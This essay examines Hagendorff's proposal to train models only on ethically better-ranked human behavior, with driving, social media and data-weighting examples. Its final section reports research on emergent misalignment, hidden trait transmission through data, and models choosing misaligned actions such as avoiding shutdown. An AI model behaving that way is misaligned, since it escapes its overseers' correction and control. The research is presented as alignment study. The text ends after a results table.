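# Hagendorff's proposal to judge training data by the ethical quality of recorded human behavior

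## Hagendorff's paper and its central claim

In machine learning, a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many of these examples are records of human behavior, such as how people drive, what they write, which links they click, and what they buy. Developers have often collected as many of these records as they could, regardless of who produced them. In *Linking Human And Machine Behavior*, Thilo Hagendorff (2021) argued that developers should instead judge the recorded behavior ethically and train their systems on records from the people who are "most competent, eligible, or morally versed" for the task.

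Hagendorff was then a postdoctoral researcher in a machine-learning research cluster at the University of Tübingen. He now leads an independent research group at the University of Stuttgart and works on AI safety, AI ethics and the behavior of generative models, according to *Thilo Hagendorff*, a profile from the Spanish research institute ELLIS Alicante.

The paper came out in September 2021 in *Minds and Machines* (volume 31, pages 563–593), thirteen months after a preprint. Hagendorff argues for his proposal, sketches how data selection might work in five applications (self-driving cars, language generation, search engines, social media and online shopping) and answers seven objections, but reports no experiment.

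### How behavior gets into a model

The proposal concerns supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input with the output the model should give, called the label. To train a car to steer itself, for example, a carmaker could use camera images of the road as inputs and the angle at which a human driver held the wheel at each moment as labels. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model computes angles close to those the drivers chose. If training succeeds, the car also steers sensibly on roads that were not among the examples.

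Hagendorff notes that most labels come from paid workers who click through images and tag them. In the steering example, the labels are instead the drivers' recorded behavior, so if the drivers cut corners, cutting corners counts as the right answer.

Behavior can also be an input. A shop's recommendation model may take the products a customer has looked at as its input and the customer's next purchase as its label, so both record something the customer did. Similarly, a language model learns to predict the next word from the words before it, and the same writer usually wrote all of them.

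### The argument in five steps

Hagendorff does not number his premises, but the argument comes apart into these:

1. People's social position and personality shape how they use digital devices.
2. Tracking software can infer those characteristics from the records that people leave behind.
3. Developers can rank the characteristics, and the behavior that goes with them, by ethical standards.
4. Models take on features of the behavior they learn from.
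5. Developers should therefore select training data that records well-ranked behavior.

To link social position to device use, Hagendorff draws on sociology, especially Pierre Bourdieu, who described society as a space in which people's positions depend on their money, education, connections and prestige. Hagendorff also cites studies of "digital inequality" showing that people of higher socioeconomic status turn more often to political and economic news and to health information, and less often to chat platforms and social networks. For personality, Hagendorff relies on theories from developmental psychology that people acquire moral sense and self-reflection as they develop, and that this growth normally makes their behavior more socially acceptable.

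Hagendorff bases his claim about tracking on a long list of existing tools. Researchers have inferred demographic details from search queries and browsing histories, signs of mental illness from written text, and personality traits from mouse movements and keystrokes. His list of measurable attributes also includes religion, intelligence, drug use and whether a person's parents separated. He concedes that monitoring people online constructs attributes rather than simply detecting them, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that tracking can often measure them successfully. The findings also mostly describe tendencies across many people, so a developer who knows that impulsive users click differently on average still knows rather little about whether a particular click was impulsive.

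Hagendorff's proposal relies heavily on the premise that models take on features of the behavior they learn from. As evidence, he cites research on discrimination, where models trained on records of people's unfair decisions make unfair decisions themselves. His proposal also requires that records of good conduct produce good machine conduct. He treats this as following from the same mechanism. It might, but the discrimination research he cites does not test it.

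Hagendorff became more careful about the wording. In the August 2020 preprint, *Ethical behavior in humans and machines*, he wrote that "people's behavior becomes machine (discriminative) behavior". In the journal version, people's behavior only "has an indirect influence" on the machine's, and he adds that the two are not equivalent. Later in the same article, however, he still writes that human behavior "becomes machine behavior via labels". Selecting the behavior would be enough if it simply passed into the machine, but if it is one influence among several, alongside the design choices that Hagendorff mentions, a developer could select the data carefully and still get a badly behaved system.

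### From n = all to a chosen subset

Statisticians write *n* for the number of cases in a sample. The big-data slogan *n* = *all* stands for the ambition to use every record there is instead of a sample. Hagendorff quotes a related slogan, "more trumps better", from the writers Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier.

Hagendorff objects that a system trained on everyone's choices reproduces a population's average without regard to moral values. A recommendation model trained on every shopper, for example, will tend to promote whatever shoppers in general buy, healthy or not. He wants to put the quality of data ahead of its quantity by replacing *n* = *all* with *n* = *X*, where *X* ⊊ *all*, meaning that *X* is only part of the whole. The model would then look for patterns only in *X*, and only those patterns would guide what it does in new situations.

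The obvious drawback is that *X* contains less data. In the preprint Hagendorff wrote that selection would not significantly restrict what the systems can do, because data are so abundant. In the journal version he weakened this to "not necessarily" and added techniques for learning from small datasets. Developers can make altered copies of existing examples, generate artificial ones, or use transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to another. From this he concludes that learning algorithms "are not reliant on data abundance".

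That goes too far. Transfer learning usually works because the model first learned from a much larger collection. A developer who trains a model on everyone's records and then continues with a small, selected set needs less selected data, but the unselected behavior has already shaped the model. To get the *n* = *X* that Hagendorff describes, someone would have to select the first collection too.

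### What "better" data means

Data quality was an established subject well before 2021, and Hagendorff reviews its usual measures. Engineers ask how many errors a dataset contains and how complete, current, consistent, precise and expensive it is. He also discusses datasheets, the standard questionnaires that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed for documenting datasets. These cover details such as who paid for a dataset and whether anyone will update it.

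Hagendorff accepts these technical measures for data about, say, the weather, but he argues that data about human behavior should also be judged by how ethical the behavior was. A set of driving records can be free of errors, complete and up to date, and still come from drivers who tailgate. The line between technical and ethical measures is a little less clear than he suggests, since his own list of technical measures includes what biases a dataset contains, and people usually ask about bias for ethical reasons.

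An ethical measure needs a scale with a better and a worse end. Hagendorff thinks psychology and sociology already contain such scales, even if the people who use them rarely say so. He calls the end that people tacitly treat as better the "attraction pole", a term he takes from the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk.

His worked example is the five-factor model, a widely used description of personality along five dimensions. On his reading each dimension has a favored end:

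| Dimension | The end Hagendorff takes to be favored |
|---|---|
| Openness | a more complex mental and experiential life |
| Conscientiousness | more impulse control in pursuit of goals |
| Extraversion | more social activity and positive emotion |
| Agreeableness | a more prosocial and communal orientation |
| Neuroticism | more emotional stability, so a low score |

Hagendorff finds similar poles in problem-solving ability, education and mental health, and observes that institutions already use such measures to decide who is fit to be put in charge of something, "at least when adopting a meritocratic perspective". The five-factor model only describes how people differ. Ranking those differences is a disputable interpretation, since it isn't obvious that an outgoing person is a better source of training data than a shy one.

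Hagendorff's position on whether his proposal ranks people changed between the preprint and the journal article. In the preprint, he treated the question largely as a matter of phrasing, suggesting that to put ranking "in a more politically correct manner", one should speak of behavior and traits instead of saying that individuals are classified. In the journal article, he commits to this distinction and states that he does not propose to rank individuals as such. The procedure hardly changed. In both versions, a developer infers what a person is like and uses the result to decide whether that person's records are fit for training.

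### The comparison with medical images

The journal version also adds an analogy that is missing from the preprint's introduction and is probably the most persuasive part of the paper. Hagendorff points out that developers who need labels for X-rays ask medical experts rather than an anonymous crowd, because experts know how to make the decision. He suggests doing the same elsewhere, and capturing only the abilities of people who are good at the task in question.

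The reasoning is sound for X-rays because whether a patient has pneumonia is a matter of fact. Radiologists sometimes disagree about it, but further tests or the course of the illness can show who was right, so it is possible to establish that trained radiologists do better than untrained people. They are also qualified for exactly the task that the model will take over.

The analogy holds fairly well for driving, because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad and investigators can count them. It is weaker for search results and social media posts. No later test shows which post a platform should have recommended, and there are no specialists, qualified by examination, whose clicks are known to be correct. Someone has to decide what a good recommendation is before anyone can say who is competent to supply the examples.

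Expert labeling differs from Hagendorff's method in another way, which applies even to driving. A radiologist who labels an image is knowingly answering the question that the model will have to answer. A person scrolling through a feed isn't answering any question, and a click may reflect a considered judgment, boredom, or a slip of the thumb. Hagendorff's method mostly collects by-products of people's lives and then tries to work out which of them should count as judgments.

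### The claim to be first

Hagendorff calls his paper the first study to describe ethical dimensions of data quality for supervised learning, and writes that concepts for selecting training data on ethical grounds were "non-existent up to this point". He allows one exception, *Don't Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a short opinion article by the technology investor William Davidow and the journalist Michael S. Malone, published in Scientific American in May 2020. He considers their suggestion to put AI on a "data diet" a rudimentary form of the same idea.

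Davidow and Malone had a rather different idea from Hagendorff's. To protect privacy, they proposed that individuals own their personal data and keep it with a trusted custodian, somewhat as people keep valuables in a safe deposit box. A lender could then see the part relevant to one loan application, and the police would need a warrant. The purpose was to make AI weaker by withholding personal information from it. Their scheme doesn't sort good conduct from bad, so a careful driver's data would be withheld along with a reckless driver's.

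Hagendorff also misdescribes Davidow and Malone's image of "virtual prisons" when he reports that they would put AI in them. In their article, automated decisions about credit, job applications or rent keep people in these prisons. Their remedy would also deprive Hagendorff's procedure of data, because he needs detailed tracking of users to find the well-behaved ones.

So the exception he grants only slightly weakens his claim to be first. Work on self-driving cars weakens it more, since engineers in that field had already selected good human driving to train on. The general form of the proposal does seem to be new. It would apply one ethical filter to every kind of behavioral data, with criteria drawn from psychology and sociology.

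### The 2022 follow-up and the paper's reception

Hagendorff returned to the idea in March 2022 with Sarah Fabi, a researcher in cognitive modeling at Tübingen. In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) reframe ethical selection as deliberate bias, using "bias" to mean any tendency or deviation from a standard, whether or not it is a fault. Fairness researchers usually try to remove bias from datasets so that a model reflects the world as it should be instead of as it is. Fabi and Hagendorff share that aim but would pursue it by deliberately skewing the data toward conduct they consider desirable.

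The authors reuse four of the five applications under new names and leave out search engines. For instance, they call training a shop's recommendations only on health-conscious and eco-conscious customers a "population bias", a term that usually means a mismatch between the people in a dataset and the people a service is for. They also repeat the medical analogy and ask developers to extend expert labeling well beyond medicine.

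The other half of the paper is about the mental shortcuts that people use when they lack time or information. Fabi and Hagendorff argue that machines could benefit from similar shortcuts, and here they do cite experiments, including a forecasting contest with 61 methods and 100,000 data series in which some simple methods beat more complex ones. They connect the two halves by suggesting that shortcuts might help a model learn from the smaller datasets that remain after ethical selection. But the forecasting result is not evidence that data from considerate people make a model considerate, and the follow-up offers no more evidence for that claim than the original did. Fabi and Hagendorff acknowledge that their work is tentative and sometimes speculative, and that it "does not contain details on technical frameworks".

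The main later development of the proposal came from Hagendorff himself. Most of the evidence and objections relevant to it come from people who were working on the same questions for other purposes, such as teaching a car to drive or choosing texts for a language model, and were not replying to him.

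## How to assess and select data by recorded conduct

Hagendorff uses the same four steps for all five applications. The developer states how the machine should behave, lists the sources of behavioral data, tracks the states and traits of the people who produced the data, and excludes or downgrades some records. States are passing conditions, such as being tired or angry, and traits are lasting characteristics, such as being impulsive or experienced.

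### The four steps for a self-driving car

The objective for a self-driving car is maximum safety. In practice, Hagendorff wants it to overtake, take corners, brake in emergencies and follow other vehicles safely.

The data come from cars that log a human driver's steering, acceleration and braking along with camera images, either in manual mode or when the driver disagrees with the autopilot. Hagendorff would also let carmakers add customer data and records from data brokers. Since the driving logs already contain most of what a driver did on the road, the extra data would mainly be used to work out what sort of person the driver is.

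Hagendorff cites accident research showing that people who cause crashes tend to be young, male, aggressive, impulsive and inexperienced, and to have lower incomes and poorer mental health. He thinks software can detect many, perhaps all, of these characteristics with some accuracy. He adds cues from inside the car, including pedal pressure, posture, head movements, speaker volume and verbal outbursts.

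Finally, the carmaker excludes or downgrades the records of drivers with the risky characteristics. This leaves a "quality data context", Hagendorff's term for a source or situation whose records are ethically fit for training. His preferred drivers have experience and good reaction times, "tend to be female", move their heads actively in traffic, keep a proper distance, accelerate modestly and rarely shout. He suggests that traffic psychologists help develop the classification. He doesn't explain how to combine these traits, so it is unclear whether a calm, experienced driver who tailgates would qualify.

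### The other four applications

| Application | Behavior wanted | Records to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Language generation | Appropriate, eloquent language that doesn't discriminate | Texts that publishers, peer reviewers or media agencies have checked, texts with many citations or links, and texts by people with strong language skills |
| Search engines | Trustworthy results of high quality | Clicks of users with "ethically desired traits"; less weight for users who often enter extremist search terms, visit poor websites or make many typos |
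| Social media | A fair public discourse and reliable information | Slow, deliberate interactions, and users with higher education and no extreme political or religious views who usually read verified information |
| Online shopping | Healthier and more sustainable purchases | Data from health-conscious and eco-conscious customers |

Language generation differs from the other cases because a developer can check who published a text without tracking its author. Hagendorff also suggests looking at authors' keystrokes and how long they wait before posting, but most existing texts lack such records. He accepts that the right selection depends on the purpose, since everyday writing can make a chatbot sound more natural.

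Search engines already rate web pages, and Hagendorff proposes that they also rate users by estimating each user's "signal quality." Some of his criteria are weak evidence of that quality. For example, someone who makes a lot of typos may still be good at telling a useful medical page from a useless one.

### The objective and what it costs

A company that adopts Hagendorff's objectives may lose money. He expects safer cars to have a competitive advantage, but he concedes that a shop that promotes sustainable, more expensive products may lose buyers, and that a platform with less engaging content will have fewer people to show advertisements to. He replies that the purpose of beneficial machine learning is to override economic pressures when they harm people, and that companies should never treat profit as their only goal. This argument explains why companies should accept the loss, but it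 doesn't make them likely to do so. Hagendorff admits that the proposal is hard to put into practice where profit is all that matters.

Hagendorff writes that advice given inside Facebook "perfectly corresponds" to his own idea. By his account, internal committees advised lowering the recommendation scores of content posted by "superusers" on the far right or far left and raising the scores of content from moderate users, but the leadership rejected the advice. His source is *Facebook Likes Extreme Content*, a short 2020 item in the AI newsletter The Batch that summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation.

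The original investigation doesn't quite support Hagendorff. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, describe a proposal called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users disproportionately favored. Under Facebook's engagement measures, someone who reacted to 1,500 posts had more influence on the algorithms than someone who reacted to 15. Hyperactive accounts were also far more partisan on average, so the change would have most affected content popular with the far right and far left. But the proposal selected these users by how active they were.

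According to people briefed on the meeting, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the team to go ahead with the proposal but to cut the weighting by 80%. The Batch item, which is Hagendorff's own source, also mentions the cut, contradicting his claim that Facebook's leadership simply turned the proposal down.

The corrected version is in some ways a better model for Hagendorff's proposal than his own version. The engineers judged something users did, without needing to infer anyone's education or politics. But Sparing Sharing limited how far content spread, which is different from choosing the records a model learns from.

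The case is also mixed evidence on whether companies will give up profit for social goals. Another Facebook team, which worked on polarization, warned that its ideas might reduce engagement and called some of them "antigrowth". But the reported objections to Sparing Sharing were about fairness. People who heard Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, recalled him asking about a hypothetical Girl Scout troop that shares heavily to promote its cookies. Kaplan told the Journal that he didn't remember the example, but that he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The day after the Journal's report, Facebook's vice president for integrity responded in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020). He dismissed the Journal's examples, without naming them, as "isolated initiatives we decided against", and wrote that the company had taken other steps against polarization, "sometimes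 at the expense of revenues". If that is right, companies will sometimes give up revenue for a social goal, though perhaps not as much as Hagendorff's proposal would need.

### Tracking and privacy

Hagendorff changed his answer to the privacy objection more than his answer to any other. In the preprint, he wrote that the charge of violating privacy "cannot be disagreed with". He added that his proposal doesn't necessarily require more tracking than companies already do, but called this defense a "weak excuse". At the end, he suggested in a single sentence working with anonymized and aggregated data.

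Hagendorff drops the concession in the journal version and relies mainly on anonymization. He names two techniques, *k*-anonymization and differential privacy. *K*-anonymization makes each person's record indistinguishable from those of at least *k* − 1 other people on the details that could identify them. Differential privacy adds random noise to a computation, so that including or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor. He grants that these methods reduce accuracy and don't fully prevent re-identification.

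Neither technique solves the privacy problem during selection. To exclude a risky driver's records, the carmaker has to link an estimate of the driver's traits to that driver's steering. It can replace the name with a number, but the number has to stay the same from trip to trip, and trips that start at the same house every morning are easy to trace to a person. Aggregation doesn't help, since an average over a thousand drivers contains no individual records to exclude. Deleting the numbers after selection would make the final training set more private, but by then the carmaker's software would already have estimated how impulsive each driver is and whether the driver has poor mental health.

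A partial solution would be for the car's own computer to do the scoring and send only the records that pass, so that the carmaker never receives the trait estimates. Hagendorff doesn't discuss this option. He mentions that better privacy protection could give companies access to sensitive data they couldn't collect before, and presents this as useful for judging data quality. People who object to surveillance would probably see that access as another reason to object.

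According to the European Commission's *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*, EU law allows purely automated decisions with legal or other significant effects on a person only if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. The conditions are tighter for special categories of personal data. Leaving someone's trips out of a training set probably has no legal or other significant effect on them, so this limit may not apply to most of what Hagendorff proposes.

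### Exclusion and downgrading as weights

Hagendorff gives no formula for the last step, but a standard one covers both of his options. The developer trains the model *f* to

minimize Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

In the steering example, *x*ᵢ is the camera image, *y*ᵢ is the driver's steering angle and *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the angle that the model computes. *L* is the loss, a number that grows with the difference between the two angles. The weight *w*ᵢ determines how much example *i* counts. When *n* = *all*, every weight is 1. Excluding an example sets its weight to 0, and downgrading it sets its weight between 0 and 1.

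Suppose a careful driver turns the wheel by 10 degrees on a bend and a risky driver turns it by 20 on the same bend. If the loss is the squared difference between the model's angle and each driver's, and both weights are 1, the model does best by choosing the average, 15 degrees. If the carmaker reduces the risky driver's weight to 0.25, the best angle becomes (10 + 0.25 × 20) / 1.25 = 12 degrees. If the risky driver's weight is 0, the best angle is 10 degrees.

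Downgrading works here because the careful driver supplies a competing example. If only the risky driver took that bend, a model flexible enough to learn the bend separately would still output 20 degrees, whether the weight was 1 or 0.01. So downgrading has the least effect where the preferred drivers left few records. Exclusion would remove the bad example, but the model would then have to extrapolate from other bends.

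Hagendorff also gives no rule for setting the weights. A carmaker would have to decide how risky a driver must be before their data counts for less, and whether long experience makes up for impulsiveness. These choices determine how much effect the weighting has. For example, Zuckerberg formally kept Sparing Sharing but cut its planned penalty by 80%.

### Judging the person, the state or the act

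The weight given to a driving record can depend on who the driver is, what state the driver was in, or what the driver did at the time. Hagendorff's criteria for good driving data mix all three. Being female is a fact about the person, a verbal outburst suggests a passing state, and following too closely is an act.

A careful driver with a long, clean record might still make a dangerous turn across oncoming traffic. A carmaker that selects training data by judging the driver would keep everything this person did, so the dangerous turn would enter the training set as an example of correct driving. The carmaker would also discard thousands of good turns by people who fit the profile of a risky driver.

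Judging the driver's state gives a different result. If the software detects that the driver was tired, the carmaker might drop the whole trip and lose many good turns along with the bad one. If the driver was alert but misjudged the gap, the bad turn stays in the data.

If the carmaker judges acts, it can remove that one turn and keep the rest. It also doesn't need a psychological profile of the driver, which reduces the privacy problem. But to recognize a dangerous turn, the software needs data on where the other vehicles were and how fast they were going, because a sudden swerve can be reckless or can save a cyclist. Judging acts still seems the best of the three options for driving, because once a carmaker can assess the maneuvers, the driver's sex or income probably adds very little information.

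Individual clicks are harder to judge, since a considered click and a bored one can look identical. Part of Hagendorff's solution for social media is to judge users' states of mind. He borrows psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, impulsive "system 1" thinking and slow, deliberate "system 2" thinking, and suggests that platforms detect the impulsive mode from how quickly people react, comment and scroll. But speed is an imperfect sign, since an expert may react quickly because the question is easy.

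His other criteria for social media are users' education and how moderate their political or religious views are. Like sex in the driving example, these are traits of the person that don't change from one click to the next, so he is ranking individuals here, although he says he doesn't. A platform that excludes everyone with extreme views also excludes the data from when they behaved well.

In the journal article, the carmaker excludes or downgrades data related to "the respective driver". In the follow-up paper, Fabi and Hagendorff instead write of data "related to unwanted driving behavior", which refers to the act. They don't comment on this small change, and they keep the earlier list of predictors, including sex, age and income.

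### When the detector makes mistakes

Any software that infers traits will misjudge some people. Hagendorff replies that his method uses aggregated data, so the result would be skewed only if the software produced "misclassifications in an overwhelming number of cases", which he considers unlikely.

An invented example shows where this goes wrong. Out of 1,000 drivers, 300 are risky and 700 are safe. A detector flags 80% of the risky drivers and mistakenly flags 20% of the safe ones. The carmaker excludes everyone flagged, which removes 240 risky and 140 safe drivers. Of the 620 who remain, 60 are risky, so the risky share falls from 30% to 9.7%.

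So far this supports Hagendorff's proposal. The detector misclassified 200 people, a fifth of the total, but the selected set is still much better than the original. More than a third of the excluded drivers were safe, but if the detector's errors among safe drivers were random, the safe drivers it kept are much like the ones it excluded.

Suppose that 200 of the 700 safe drivers drive mainly in cities. They brake often and follow closely because of traffic, and the detector misclassifies this as aggression. It flags 50% of them, but only 8% of the other 500 safe drivers. It therefore wrongly flags 100 city drivers and 40 others, the same total of 140 as before.

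| | All 1,000 drivers | Kept, with errors spread evenly | Kept, with errors concentrated on city drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers the detector misjudges | – | 200 | 200 |
| Risky share | 30% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| City drivers among the safe drivers | 28.6% | 28.6% | 17.9% |

The overall error rate hasn't changed, but the model is now trained on far fewer examples of safe city driving, so it might become less reliable in cities. A detector can therefore skew the data even without a high error rate if its mistakes fall mostly on one group. A carmaker that checks only the overall error rate would miss this.

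Downgrading would soften the effect. If flagged drivers keep a weight of 0.5, city drivers account for 23.8% of the safe drivers' total weight, but the risky drivers' share of all the weight rises back to 22.2%. The carmaker could instead give the remaining city drivers extra weight. To do that, it would need to know who they are and how often the detector misjudges them, which is harder if the scoring happens inside the car to protect privacy. These 100 drivers may also be untypical, because their driving looked least like city driving.

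### Publishing the criteria

Users might also object that they never find out how a company selected the data behind its systems. Hagendorff answers that companies "could and should have no problems whatsoever making transparency statements", and he wants them to describe and justify their criteria before using such systems. He expects this to show that the criteria match widely shared values. He argues that most people would agree that cars should be safe, shops should promote sustainable habits and search engines shouldn't foster extremism.

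Even if Hagendorff is right about that, people would be agreeing only with the objectives. Someone who wants safe cars may still object when a carmaker gives less weight to the trips of men or of people with low incomes. Publishing the criteria would at least make that disagreement public. On social media, publishing them would also help people cheat, since a spammer who knows that slow reactions count for more can program a bot to wait before reacting.

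To check the selection, outsiders would need to know, besides the criteria, whether the company judged persons, states or acts, what weights it used, and how often it wrongly flagged each group. In the invented example, the carmaker could truthfully announce that it had removed four-fifths of the risky drivers without disclosing that it had also removed half of the safe city drivers.

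## Does training on good conduct produce good machine behavior?

Hagendorff relies on research on discrimination for evidence that models take on features of the behavior they learn from. Even there, the result depends on what the label records, as the theoretical paper *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows with the example of police searches.

Suppose officers search members of group A when they see at least a 20% chance of finding contraband, but search members of group B when they see at least a 5% chance, and the groups are otherwise alike. A model that learns to predict whom officers search will pick out more of group B, so it reproduces the officers' bias. A model that learns only from completed searches, and predicts whether a search finds anything, will rate group B as the lower risk, because officers searched group B on weaker grounds and found contraband less often.

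Models reproduce human conduct most directly when that conduct is the label they learn to predict, as in Hagendorff's steering example or a recommender that predicts clicks. But measuring how much a model improves when its training data is selected for good conduct requires comparing two models that differ only in the conduct they learned from, and few studies do exactly that.

### Driving

By its own description, Tesla selects good human driving to train Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that drives the car while a human watches. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, Tesla writes that the neural network at the software's core learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". The phrase does not specify whether Tesla selects good drivers or good maneuvers.

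In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with a former Tesla engineer and nine former Tesla data labelers who had marked good and bad driving in video clips. Five of them said the clips regularly showed the software speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive "Mad Max" mode. Reuters did not see the videos.

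The speeding may have causes other than a failure of selection. Good drivers often exceed the limit when the traffic around them does, so the network may be imitating them correctly. Tesla also wants some of this behavior, since it asks European regulators to let the software exceed the detected limit to match surrounding traffic. An aggressive mode is also a product decision, regardless of the data the network learned from.

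Tesla's crash figures don't show whether training on good conduct produces good machine behavior either. The company reports 40% to 69% lower rates of major collisions, depending on road type, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures compare software plus a supervising driver with a driver alone. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that the figures are not causal estimates. To measure the effect of selecting the training data, Tesla would need to compare its network with an otherwise identical one trained on unselected driving.

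Engineers at Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had found a limit to the approach years earlier. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what human demonstrators do. They had about 26 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of driving. In simulation, a model that only imitated the experts stopped at signs and red lights and kept to its lane. But when the engineers started the car off-center and at an angle before a bend, it never recovered in 20 trials.

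Small errors accumulate when a model learns to drive by imitating experts. A slight steering mistake puts the car where an expert would rarely be, so the model has few examples of what to do next and makes a larger mistake. Careful drivers seldom drift toward the curb, so there are few recordings of them steering back, and the Waymo data contained no real collisions.

To create the missing situations, the engineers took real drives, shifted the car sideways or lengthwise by up to half a meter, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. They gave these altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the model would not learn to swerve. With the altered examples, the model recovered in half of the trials. The engineers then added penalties for hitting objects or leaving the road, and reduced the influence of imitation, either by halving its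 weight or by ignoring it for a random half of the examples. Both versions recovered in every trial.

On recorded expert drives, the model that only imitated predicted the expert's path more accurately than the final model did, even though the final model drove far better. Closer resemblance to a good driver therefore did not mean better driving.

ChauffeurNet shows that good demonstrations were not enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selecting good drivers, because every version learned from the same experts and none from ordinary drivers. It also suggests a drawback of selection that Hagendorff doesn't consider. Less skillful drivers probably drift and correct themselves more often, so a carmaker that excludes them may lose useful examples of recovery and have to simulate them instead.

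### Deliberate and impulsive choices

More direct evidence supports Hagendorff's advice to train social media platforms on slow, deliberate use. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four movies from a list. Each movie came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name suggested a race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so a name carried no information about the movie.

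They also randomly gave people either five or 15 minutes. Those with five minutes were warned that this was not much time and saw a clock counting down in milliseconds, while those with 15 were told that this was plenty. Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a movie if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants.

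The researchers then trained the same kind of algorithm separately on each set of choices and tested both versions on the same held-out participants. The version trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the version trained on unhurried choices.

This experiment is close to the comparison that Hagendorff's proposal needs. Because people were randomly assigned to be rushed or not, the two groups should be similar, and the difference can be attributed to their state while choosing. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that some people are better sources of data than others. It also tested only one kind of bad conduct, favoritism toward one's own group, and the unhurried data reduced that favoritism but did not eliminate it.

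In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the algorithm trained on rushed choices again showed more favoritism than the one trained on unhurried choices, 3.3 ranking places against 1.9. But the men's own choices showed no statistically significant favoritism in either condition, and the estimate was slightly larger for the unhurried group (0.8 points against 0.5). Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm can reveal a bias too faint to detect in individual choices, because it averages over many of them and turns small differences in clicks into whole places in a ranking. That explains why the rankings showed some favoritism, but not why the rushed data produced more of it when the rushed men showed no more of it themselves.

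Agan (2025), in a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger repeat of the experiment with two comparisons of 1,600 people each. According to the registration, the new design could reliably detect a difference in favoritism of 2.1 percentage points or more. The first experiment used a smaller sample and found a difference of only 1.7 points between rushed and unhurried people, so its finding is less secure than it looks. The registration was last updated in July 2025 and contains no results.

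In the 2023 paper, the researchers also compared two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which learns from quick reactions to posts, and People You May Know, which learns from the more considered decision to add a friend. Among 662 American users, News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than other posts the user had rated as equally interesting. The researchers found no such gap in the friend suggestions. They found the same pattern in India, with religion in place of race. These audits are consistent with the laboratory result, but they don't isolate the cause, because the two algorithms differ in many ways besides how deliberately people behave.

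The researchers knew which participants were rushed in the laboratory because they had rushed them, but a platform would have to infer this about its users. Agan and colleagues suggest asking users how much thought they give to each kind of action, such as writing a comment or pausing over a post. The platform could then use the differences between the more and less automatic actions to estimate the bias and correct its rankings. This would keep the useful part of Hagendorff's advice without building a psychological profile of every user.

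### Bad examples in language models

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust its behavior with smaller sets of chosen examples and feedback. Adjusting an existing model on a small dataset is called fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad example can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code. The models' output on other subjects then included, for instance, claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model's behavior or stated views are ones its developers and users would not want.

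The effect isn't limited to one dataset. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it under diverse training conditions, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied across test questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its later answers would be. The model's earlier training seems to matter as well as the bad examples, which is a problem for a developer who selects only the last batch of training data.

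These results support Hagendorff's concern about bad data and extend it. He expects a model to pick up the conduct in its examples, but these models also picked up conduct that their examples didn't contain. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's coauthors, mentions that narrow good training may likewise generalize into an "emergent alignment", but experiments with bad examples can't establish that it does.

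Inspecting training examples may not be enough to keep the bad ones out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still misalign a second model.

The number experiment is weak evidence for Hagendorff's method. The source mattered even when the content looked harmless, but the source was another language model. The experiment gives no reason to think that a careless driver's well-executed turn carries a hidden trace of carelessness.

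### Adding good examples and removing bad ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested both good and bad examples in the first stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model received the ordinary mixture of text, and another received it with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received the ordinary mixture plus synthetic texts, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

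The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI with its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. They had based the synthetic texts on some of these scenarios and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic texts | Scenarios kept back |
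|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

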